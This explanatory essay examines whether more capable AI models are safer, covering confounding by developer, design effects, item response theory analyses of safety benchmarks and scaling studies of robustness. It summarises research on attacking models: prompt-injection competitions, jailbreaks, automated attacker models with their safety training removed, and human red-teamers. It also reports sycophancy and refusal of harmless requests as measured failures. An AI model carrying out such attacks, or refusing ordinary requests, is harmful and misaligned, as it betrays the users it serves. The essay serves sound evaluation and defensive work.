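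Still, a weak correlation is little help in predicting the next model's failure rate. If the true correlation is −0.31, predicting from the fitted line reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with always guessing the average failure rate. At −0.74 the reduction would be about a third. The competition data support the claim that nobody has shown a dependable trend, but not the stronger claim that none exists.

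### Confounding by developer and release date

A confounder is something related to both capability and safety that can create, hide or reverse a relation between them. The developer is an obvious candidate. Consider two invented developers, P and Q, with three models each:

| Developer | Capability scores | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| P | 140, 145, 150 | 20%, 21%, 22% |
| Q | 150, 155, 160 | 8%, 9%, 10% |

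A line fitted to all six models has a slope of −0.64, so failure rates appear to fall 0.64 percentage points for each extra point of capability. But within each developer's models the slope is +0.2, so the more capable ones fail more often. The pooled line falls only because Q's models are more capable and much safer on average. At a capability score of 150, where the two developers overlap, P's model fails 22% of the time and Q's fails 8%.

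The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within developers, which is +0.2, and the slope between the developers' averages. P's models average 145 in capability with a failure rate of 21%, and Q's average 155 with 9%, so the slope between developers is −1.2. The weights are the shares of the spread in capability that lie within developers (40%) and between them (60%). The pooled slope is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−1.2), or −0.64.

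Which slope to use depends on whether the claim describes released models or predicts a new one. The slope of −0.64 correctly describes the six released models. But suppose P is about to release a model with a capability score of 155. The pooled line predicts a failure rate of about 12%, while extrapolating from P's earlier models gives 23%. If Q's better results come from its safety training, P won't get them just by making its models more capable.

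Release date can have the same effect. Suppose P released its three models in 2024 and Q released its three in 2025. Q's lower failure rates might then reflect safety methods that became available to everyone in 2025, rather than anything particular to Q. No analysis of these six models could separate the two explanations, because the developers have no release year in common. A developer's later models also tend to be more capable, so the small increase in P's failure rate could come from greater capability or from a decision made over the same period to have the models refuse less often.

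An analyst can adjust for the developer by fitting parallel lines, with a separate height for each developer and one shared slope. In the example, this means making three estimates from six models, and adding release date requires a fourth. Trends fitted to only a few models rarely have enough data for this adjustment. With four models from four developers, as in FAR.AI's comparison, the four heights can fit the results perfectly for any slope, so the slope can't be estimated.

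In the prompt-injection competition, a developer's more capable models tended to be more robust, the reverse of the pattern within developers in the invented example. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than its Nova 1 Premier. OpenAI's two models were close in both capability and robustness. In the pooled data, differences between developers may therefore be hiding a protective effect of capability.

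The evidence that capability tracks robustness within model families is thin, and Dziemian and colleagues say only that the two "might correlate". If capability made no difference, the three Claude models would still fall in the observed order one time in six and the two Nova models one time in two, so both would happen together one time in 12. The Claude comparison is also confounded, because Haiku ran with extended reasoning and the other two models did not.

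### How much related models add

Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses as well as mistakes. For example, Zou and colleagues found similar patterns of vulnerability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. Here it is the share of variation in failure rates that comes from differences between developers rather than between models from the same developer. It is zero when a developer's models are no more alike than models from different developers, and one when all of a developer's models have the same failure rate.

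The design effect converts this similarity into a loss of information. For an estimated average, with m models from each developer, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The design effect is the factor by which similarity among models from the same developer increases the variance of the average. Suppose an evaluator estimates the average failure rate of frontier models by testing 12, four from each of three developers. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The estimate is then about as precise as one from 12 / 2.5, or 4.8, unrelated models.

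Testing more models from the same developers soon adds little information. Thirty models from these three developers would count as about 5.5 independent models, and adding more could never bring the total above six. Twelve models from 12 different developers would count as 12. In the invented case of P and Q, the intraclass correlation is about 0.99, so the six models count as only about two when estimating an average.

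The effective sample size shrinks less in the competitions, because they include more developers. If the intraclass correlation were again 0.5, the 13 models in the prompt-injection competition would be equivalent to about nine independent models. The 22 models from eight developers in the 2025 competition would be equivalent to 12 at most, and fewer if a few developers supplied most of them. These figures depend on an assumed correlation. An evaluator could not estimate the real value precisely from so few developers, several of which have only one model.

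Applying the same correction to a slope can be badly wrong, because the right correction depends on whether capability varies mainly within developers or between them. Suppose each developer's four models all have the same capability score, but the three developers are at different levels. Anything that makes one developer unusually safe then moves all four of its points together, which looks just like an effect of capability. The full design effect of 2.5 applies, and the 12 models again count as 4.8 independent ones.

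Now suppose each developer offers four models spread over the same range of capability. An unusually safe developer shifts its whole set of points down without tilting it, so its safety doesn't distort the slope. The similarity between its models even helps, because it makes comparisons within the developer more precise. For an ordinary fitted line with equal numbers of models per developer, the general formula is:

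design effect for a slope = 1 + (m − 1) × (intraclass correlation of capability) × (intraclass correlation of the scatter around the line)

When every developer covers the same range, the intraclass correlation of capability takes its lowest possible value, −1/(m − 1), or −1/3 here. If the scatter has an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 0.5, so the 12 models give as precise a slope as 24 unrelated models with the same spread of capability. Real collections of models fall between these extremes. A series of releases from one developer avoids differences between developers, but its slope may not hold for other developers.

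### How well the developer predicts safety

The developer's name can look like a better predictor of failure rates than it is. Six of the nine developers in the prompt-injection competition had only one model in it, and a developer's average always fits its only model perfectly. Even if the 13 failure rates were pure noise, the nine developer averages would account for about two-thirds of their variation on average, while a straight line through the capability scores would account for about 8%. Capability actually accounted for about 10%. A higher R² would therefore not be enough to show that the developer predicts failure rates better than capability does.

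A fairer test is whether a developer's earlier models predict its later ones, and Anthropic's have. Claude models were the most robust in both the 2025 competition and the later prompt-injection competition, and Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. The agreement is more convincing because these tests used different scenarios and models.

Other developers have been less consistent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models they tested, xAI's Grok 4 ranked with OpenAI's models, just behind Claude. In FAR.AI's later comparison, Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four. The two tests covered different kinds of attack, so Grok's lower rank doesn't show that xAI's safeguards got worse, only that a developer's rank in one kind of test may not carry over to another.

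The change between Google's models is clearer because both faced the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the rerun attacks and the newer Gemini 3 Pro on 16%. The set was somewhat unfair to the older model because it included 344 attacks chosen for having already worked on that model. But even if all 344 had succeeded again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed on about 37% of the others. A forecast based on Google's record would have predicted a much less robust model than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas one based on the new model's greater capability would at least have got the direction right.

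## The case for larger pools and controlled comparisons

With only a few recent releases, researchers can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the developer. Even the results of the competitions with 13 and 22 models were consistent with most possible relations between capability and safety. To address this, some researchers score many more models, so that chance and any one developer matter less. Others vary the capability of a single model or training recipe while keeping everything else the same.

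### Twenty-six chat models

Ren and colleagues used a larger pool of 26 chat models in 2024. For each safety benchmark, they arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation with their capability score across the same 26 models. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, at 4.85. All of them are far behind the current frontier, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its results.

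They used familiar correlations for comparison. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability benchmarks in the study correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark that tracks the capability score this closely is hard to tell apart from another capability test. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low.

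Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had correlations with capability well above that. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. People tend to prefer the answers of more capable assistants, so a safety trend on either benchmark would partly reflect capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain in capability as progress on safety.

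*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with capability. Truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks improved with capability. Bias and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were only weakly correlated with it. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and on a test where models score higher for knowing less about weapons.

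A pool of 26 models is enough to identify the strongest correlations with capability, but too small to classify middling ones as low or high. For an observed correlation of 0.40, which is the cut-off, the usual formula gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.68. A benchmark at the cut-off could therefore have almost no relation to capability, or one as strong as the average relation between two capability benchmarks. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the formula's intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations and it assumes the models are unrelated, while the pool includes relatives such as Llama-3 8B and 70B. For MT-Bench, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.90, clearly above the cut-off.

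A LessWrong commenter, shash42, raised the more basic objection that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety work. The correlation may therefore reflect how AI has developed so far more than anything about the benchmark. An analyst could deliberately lower the correlation by adding heavily safety-trained models to the pool.

In reply, adamk, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on which models and capability benchmarks the analyst chooses. He did not claim they would persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow. He also thought the method made the most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family.

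The reply leaves a useful descriptive claim but not the causal one. It also shows that the two remedies conflict, because limiting the analysis to one family removes many differences in safety training but would cut a pool of 26 models to a handful.

### Scoring models as exam candidates

Later studies used far more models and scored them differently, using item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams. It treats each prompt as a question and each model as a candidate. From the table of passes and failures, it estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

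They used a version with two parameters per prompt:

probability of the rewarded response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This has the same form as the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it applies to single prompts instead of whole benchmarks. θ is the model's "ability", which here means only its tendency to give the response that the benchmark counts as a pass. On most of the eight benchmarks, a model passes by refusing a harmful request, but on OR-Bench-Hard it passes by answering a harmless request that looks harmful. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If a prompt has a difficulty of 0 and a model has an ability of 1, the model passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time when it is 0.5.

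An ordinary pass rate gives every prompt the same weight, including those that almost every model passes. Item response theory gives more weight to prompts that distinguish between models, and it can put models on the same scale even if they answered different prompts. It also reduces the number of prompts needed to test each model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a program choose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. For three of the benchmarks, ten prompts chosen this way estimated a new model's full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. Using fewer prompts per model makes it practical to test larger pools, although the number of frontier models stays the same.

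Of the 192 models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks. The analysis of what the benchmarks measure used only 134 of these, because the grader had left at least one response from each of the other 35 unscored.

The pool is also less varied than its size suggests. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 36 of the 192. When the researchers retested 16 entries, two behaved like the same model under different names. Few of the models were at the frontier. The only Anthropic models with complete data were Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 generation appeared only in its mini and nano sizes. An evaluator who wants a hundred or more models has to include many small and old ones, and a trend across those may not hold at the frontier.

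### What the safety benchmarks measure

For each of the 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated eight abilities, one per benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%.

The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness separates models that refuse a lot from models that answer a lot. It was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but fairly closely related to contextual harm (0.65). Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors rather than three, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as firmly established.

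The most important result for safety trends is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated with each other at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests.

A strong negative correlation between two kinds of safety score limits how strongly both can rise with capability. If their correlation is −0.77 and each has the same correlation c with capability, then c² can't exceed (1 − 0.77)/2, so c can't exceed about 0.34. If refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.60 with capability, answering harmless ones could have a correlation of at most 0.05 across the same models, which would be a negligible upward trend.

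The five-model example shows how the choice of score can change the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator also sends each model 200 harmless requests that look harmful, and the models wrongly refuse some of them:

| Model | Capability score | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 18% | 4% | 11% |
| B | 145 | 15% | 6% | 10.5% |
| C | 150 | 16% | 5% | 10.5% |
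| D | 155 | 9% | 12% | 10.5% |
| E | 160 | 8% | 14% | 11% |

The failure rate on harmful requests still falls by 0.52 percentage points for each point of capability, while the failure rate on harmless requests rises by 0.52 points, so the average of the two has a slope of exactly zero. Whether the same five models appear to have become safer, more obstructive or neither therefore depends on which score is used.

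Averaging benchmark scores therefore doesn't solve the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the eight benchmarks in a plain average had a mean correlation of only 0.10. They got a much more consistent measure by averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a reversed OR-Bench-Hard. The reversal raised the mean correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78, but it also means that a model gains points for refusing harmless requests. The resulting average is a good measure of strictness, but an evaluator still has to decide how much strictness is desirable.

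Their study has no capability score, so it can't show the direction of any of these trends. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, comes closer. It analysed 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten from Ai2's own safety suite. Using a version of item response theory that allows several abilities per model, Ai2 found two main ones, which it identified as general reasoning and safety.

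Across the same 100 models, scores on the safety benchmarks correlated very differently with general reasoning. The correlation was 0.85 for BBQ, a test of social bias. Many BBQ questions require the model to keep track of who did what, so a model that reasons poorly can fail without being biased. The correlation was −0.89 for WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and counts a lack of it as safe. An evaluator who chose BBQ would conclude that safety rises with capability, while one who chose WMDP would conclude that it falls. Ai2 estimated reasoning from all 16 benchmarks, including these two, which probably makes both correlations somewhat more extreme.

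HarmBench's correlation with reasoning was 0.32, with a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.49. The prompt injection competition found a relation of almost the same strength, but with only 13 models, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Being able to detect a relation of this size is the clearest benefit of a larger pool, although the two results concern different behaviour. The models in Ai2's analysis were all released by March 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about more recent ones.

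### Easy tests and unstable estimates

A larger pool doesn't help if nearly every model passes the test. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited Stanford University's public HELM Safety leaderboard, using its results for 81 models. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. These three datasets are saturated, meaning they leave little room to tell the models apart. A trend fitted to them would look nearly flat even if newer models had improved a great deal on harder requests.

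Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the models. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the HarmBench results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and tested how well each predicted the hidden ones. Statistical models with separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted better than any with a single score. Separating direct from embedded requests still improved the predictions after they removed the copyright prompts.

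Copyright prompts differed most clearly from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the text, and Mazeika and colleagues had already found that the largest models failed more often on such prompts. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of the HarmBench items in the audit, so part of a HarmBench score could get worse as capability increases while the rest improves.

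Combining different behaviours can also distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 on overall refusal ability and tested whether equally able models passed each prompt equally often. They found differences on 13 prompts, but only one remained when they matched the models separately for each type of request. They warn that the finer matching may have hidden real differences between the developers. They also note that models from one developer aren't independent of one another, which may have inflated the original count of 13.

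The audit rests on a modest number of models. Human exams often have thousands of candidates, while AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how this affects estimates of ability and difficulty. They simulated results under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks, so that they knew the true values, and then tried to recover those values with four estimation methods. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and prompt-level estimates when the pool of models was small or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both are often true of pools of related models.

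Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the same problem. They split their models into two halves and picked the 25 prompts that best separated the models in one half. On AdvBench, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated ability to separate models when tested on the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values raised this to 68%. Without those assumptions, about 90 models were too few to give reliable estimates for individual prompts.

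The critique weakens some findings more than others. Claims that one prompt is especially informative, or that one model ranks just above another, need accurate estimates. The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is large enough to check by correlating ordinary pass rates, without item response theory. The audit's central finding is also fairly safe, because it rests on how well the fitted statistical models predicted hidden responses. But those responses came from the same 81 AI models, so the test doesn't show that the pattern extends to new ones.

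### Six hundred pairs but 29 targets

A study that counts combinations of models can also look larger than it is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, but the pairs came from only 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers belonged to five model families, and the researchers had removed the attackers' safety training so that they would cooperate.

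The target is the unit of analysis for the claim that more capable targets are harder to break. If a developer gave one model weak safeguards, every attacker would do better against it, so all the attacker-target pairs that include it would show the same weakness. Testing with more attackers, much like testing with more prompts, measures each target's vulnerability more thoroughly but doesn't increase the number of targets.

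The researchers plotted vulnerability against capability, with one point per target. The highest attack success rate was lower for targets that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. The curve fitted to 25 targets had an R² of 0.83, but the researchers left out four early Llama models that were much more robust than the curve implied. They suspect that these four had unusually heavy or specific safety training, which a trend based on capability alone doesn't account for. Later Llama models followed the common pattern.

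Panfilov and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each target, relating attack success to the capability gap between attacker and target. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled the data within each target. This measures how much a curve could change with different attackers, but not how much the overall pattern depends on the choice of targets. The 29 curves also share attackers, so they aren't independent.

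A curve based on the Qwen2.5 family closely matched results for more capable Google and OpenAI models that were not used to fit it. This is better evidence than a high R² on the models used for fitting, although the new models again came from only a few developers.

The close fit seems to conflict with the Gray Swan data, in which capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Part of the explanation is probably that Panfilov and colleagues tested a wider range of targets, from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to OpenAI's o3, while the competitions compared models of more similar capability. The attackers in Panfilov's study were also no more capable than a mid-sized open model. A frontier target could easily outmatch such an attacker and still fail against a skilled person.

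### One model with more time to reason

A controlled comparison avoids the confounding by developer and release date that remains in any pool of released models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, while each model's parameters, training and developer stayed the same. Extra reasoning generally makes these models more capable, and the researchers did not train them against the attacks in the study.

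In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore an attached passage in which the attacker urged it to answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained hidden instructions. These tasks have a clear right answer, so there is no dispute about whether an attack worked.

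The results for harmful requests were less consistent. More reasoning improved robustness against 35 known jailbreaks, but the researchers found little evidence that it helped when another language model could rewrite the requests freely. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same subject, which the model could give without clearly breaking its rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules and a mismatch with the grader rather than a failure of robustness. The distinction matters less for a safety trend, because the measured failure rate would stay high either way.

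They also ran a blind, randomised test on o1-preview with 40 human attackers, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced. The attackers worked until they had 20 successful prompts at each level:

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at the other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

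The average number of attempts roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. A rough 95% interval for that ratio is 1.1 to 3.7, based on only 20 successes per level and assuming that every attempt within a level had the same chance of success. The middle three levels show no steady improvement.

The figures in the bottom row are harder to interpret. Level 1 faced attacks that people had found against levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced attacks found against levels 1 to 4. If it takes a stronger attack to beat a model that reasons for longer, level 1 faced stronger attacks on average than level 5 did, which could explain part of the difference.

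The researchers set the reasoning level and randomised its order, so the change in attempts is good evidence that reasoning caused the improvement in o1-preview. For a claim about models in general, the sample is two closely related models from one developer, not five models, and the human test covers only one.

The effect may also depend on how the developer trained the model. Zaremba and colleagues write that a model must already be able to tell instructions apart from data and know the rules it should apply, because extra reasoning can't supply either. Reasoning can then help it apply those rules to an unfamiliar case. If some models never learned the rules, that could be one reason why reasoning made so little difference to the models from several developers in the Gray Swan competitions. Frontier models also become more capable through larger size, better data and further training, and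 the experiment changed none of these.

### One recipe at many sizes

Researchers can vary size in a similar way. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia suits comparisons across sizes because its developers trained every size in a consistent way on the same public data. Howe and colleagues note that an earlier study of attacks on language models had only three sizes, too few to show a clear trend.

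Most of the experiments used classifiers, which assign a text to one of two categories, such as spam or not spam. The smallest models can't write useful answers to harmful requests, but they can learn to classify, so the researchers could fairly compare models across three orders of magnitude in size. An automated attack then added a short string of text to each example to make the model change its answer. The researchers counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of ability for a lack of robustness.

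Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The results for Qwen2.5 also varied by task. The researchers ran each classification experiment with at least three random seeds, so the differences between tasks are unlikely to come from a single unlucky run.

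The pattern was clearer for the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training. When the researchers used attacks to try to make them comply with harmful requests, robustness improved steadily with size. The researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. The smallest model had refused just over half, probably the most obviously harmful ones, so the comparison may understate the larger models' advantage.

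Howe and colleagues think larger models make better use of safety training, and a separate experiment supports this. When they trained classifiers on successful attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Capability may therefore improve safety mainly by making a developer's safety training more effective. However, Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness within six families of chat models, so the steady improvement in Qwen2.5 may not be typical.

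The Pythia experiments isolate the effect of size more cleanly than any comparison of released models by keeping the training recipe fixed. This also makes them unlike frontier development, where the recipe changes with every generation. The largest classifier had fewer than 12 billion parameters and only had to choose between two labels. The control is weaker for Qwen2.5 because Alibaba hasn't published the training data and the models went through several further stages of training.

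If Howe and colleagues are right, a forecast for the next frontier model must account for its developer's plans for safety training as well as its expected capability. A large pool could help test this if it contained several models from each of many developers. An analyst could then estimate the slope within each developer's models and compare the slopes of developers with heavy and light safety training. Developers would have to disclose how much safety training each model received, but Panfilov and colleagues note that such disclosure is rare.

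## What three to six models can show

Most claims about the newest models rest on a handful of releases, without a controlled experiment. Suppose an evaluator measured every model's capability and failure rate exactly, and no two models shared a developer or training data. The trend would still be uncertain, because unrelated measures often appear correlated by chance across so few models.

### How easily a few points line up

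The usual test of a correlation r across n models calculates

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with the values of t that unrelated scores would produce. The formula uses n − 2 because any two points fit a line perfectly, so only the remaining points reveal how far models scatter around it. The test assumes that this scatter follows a bell curve. A ranking test, based on Spearman's correlation, avoids that assumption.

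| Models | Correlation needed for p below 0.05 | Chance that unrelated scores correlate at ±0.9 or beyond | Smallest p a perfect ranking can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 | 29% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 10% | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.878 | 4% | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.811 | 1% | 0.003 |

With four models, if the scores are unrelated and follow a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so one result in 20 falls beyond ±0.95. With three models, correlations near −1 or +1 are more likely than correlations near 0.

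The last column comes from counting possible rankings. Three models can be ranked by failure rate in six ways, and two of those match the capability order perfectly, one rising and one falling. Even a perfect ranking therefore has a p-value of 2/6. A two-sided test, which counts trends in both directions, can never give a significant result from the ranking of three or four models alone. An evaluator who commits to one direction before seeing the data can halve these values. A perfect ranking of four models then becomes significant, at 0.042, but a perfect ranking of three does not, at 0.17.

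In the five-model example, the correlation is −0.93 and the standard test gives a p-value of 0.024. Shuffling the failure rates gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, because 6 of the 120 possible pairings have a trend at least as strong as the observed one, three falling and three rising. The ranking test gives 0.083, because models B and C are out of order. All three tests are legitimate, but only the standard test gives a p-value below 0.05.

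The result also depends on the last model, E. Without it, the slope is still −0.52 percentage points per point of capability, but the correlation weakens to −0.87 and p rises to 0.13.

### The interval for a correlation

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of correlations that fit the data. It can't be symmetrical around the estimate, since a correlation of −0.93 has little room below it and a lot above. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert r to a scale without limits:

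z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. For the five-model example, z is −1.63 and the standard error is 1/√2, or 0.71. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of −3.02 to −0.24, or correlations from −0.995 to −0.24. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an almost perfect relation to one in which capability accounts for about 6% of the variation in failure rates.

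If the five models had a more ordinary correlation of −0.5, the interval would run from −0.96 to 0.68, so even the direction of the trend would be uncertain.

With three models, Fisher's formula divides by zero, so the interval is undefined and the method cannot rule out any correlation. With four, the standard error is 1, and an observed correlation of −0.95 has an interval from −0.999 to 0.13. This interval includes zero, even though the standard test gives a p-value of exactly 0.05. The two results differ because Fisher's formula is only a rough approximation for so few points.

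### Power and exaggeration

The same conversion shows how many models a study needs. StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a help page for a statistics program, bases its calculation on it. For 80% power at the usual significance threshold:

models needed = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

Here z is the converted value of the true correlation, 1.96 sets the significance threshold and 0.84 sets the power. A true correlation of 0.5 converts to 0.55, so the study needs 3 + 26 = 29 models. The table also shows how a five-model study would do, assuming both scores follow a bell curve.

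| True correlation (either direction) | Models needed for 80% power | Power with five models | Share of significant five-model results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 67% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 7% | 12% |

Five models are a reasonable sample only if the relation is nearly perfect. Even at a true correlation of 0.9, a study of five models would miss the trend about one time in three.

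Low power makes a study likely to miss a real trend, and it also makes the significant results misleading. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe how a significant estimate can have the wrong sign (a Type S error) or the wrong magnitude (a Type M error). They measure Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For estimates that follow a bell curve, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

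With five models, a correlation has to reach 0.878 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction must overstate it by a factor of at least 1.76. Capability would account for 25% of the variation in failure rates, but each of those studies would report at least 77%. They would reach significance only because their samples happened to be unusually extreme.

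The method needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because an exaggerated estimate would make the study look more powerful than it was. Gelman and Carlin show this with a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Earlier research on births suggested a true difference of well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from such a survey would have the wrong sign, and significant estimates would average eight times the true difference in size. Thousands of observations can be too few if the effect is small compared with the noise.

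The prompt-injection competition found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and failure rate across 13 models, which gives a rough outside estimate for safety trends. If the true correlation is about −0.3, a five-model study would find a significant trend only 7% of the time. Those significant trends would be at least 2.9 times as strong as the true one, and about one in eight would show more capable models failing more often.

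*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later article in a psychology methods journal, argues that these calculations help neither in designing a study nor in interpreting its results, and that it is better to test against the smallest effect that would matter. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use these tools because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. Neither objection makes a short trend more reliable. The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to results that pass a threshold, and an evaluator can avoid it by reporting every trend with its interval. Informal comparisons can have the same bias without any p-value if people write about large changes and ignore small ones.

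### What each unit of analysis answers

If an evaluator treats each of the 1,000 graded responses in the five-model example as an independent data point, the slope is still −0.52, but the p-value falls from 0.024 to about 0.0006.

The two analyses give similar standard errors for the slope, 0.12 when the evaluator estimates it from the scatter of the five models and 0.15 when they calculate it from the number of responses. The analyses differ in how much they assume. Fitting a line to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the evaluator has to allow for having underestimated it. The 95% interval therefore extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the slope, from −0.91 to −0.13. The response-level analysis assumes that models depart from the line only because of chance in the prompts and responses, so it uses the usual 1.96 standard errors and gives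 an interval from −0.82 to −0.22.

If models also differ for reasons other than capability, such as their safety training, that assumption fails, and adding prompts makes false positives more common. Suppose capability has no effect, but models' true failure rates typically differ from the average by four percentage points. With 200 prompts per model, the response-level test would find a significant trend in about 31% of such sets of five models, instead of the intended 5%. With 20,000 prompts per model, it would find one in about 91%. The five models' true failure rates would differ, and the test would detect whatever slope those differences happened to produce. The test on five points would keep its 5% false-positive rate in both cases.

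The response-level p-value is still appropriate for a claim about A to E alone, if it is adjusted for their having faced the same prompts. The p-value of 0.024 is appropriate for a claim about more capable models in general, if A to E are typical of them. A claim about developers has to be tested with one data point per developer. If the five models came from three developers, the evaluator would have three averages, and their correlation would have to be at least 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level.

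### Predicting the next model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a capability score of 170, ten points above model E. The fitted line predicts a failure rate of 13.2 − 0.52 × 20, or 2.8%. The standard error of that prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

where s is the typical scatter of models around the line, x is the new model's capability, x̄ is the average capability of the old models and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. In the example s is 1.93 percentage points, and the three terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 1.6. The 1 is the new model's own scatter, the 0.2 is uncertainty about the height of the line and the 1.6 is uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the distance from the average, so predictions get worse quickly outside the range of the data.

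The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The 95% prediction interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the predicted failure rate, from −7.5% to 13.1%. The upper end is close to the average failure rate of the five existing models, so we can't rule out from this trend that the new model will be no safer than they were.

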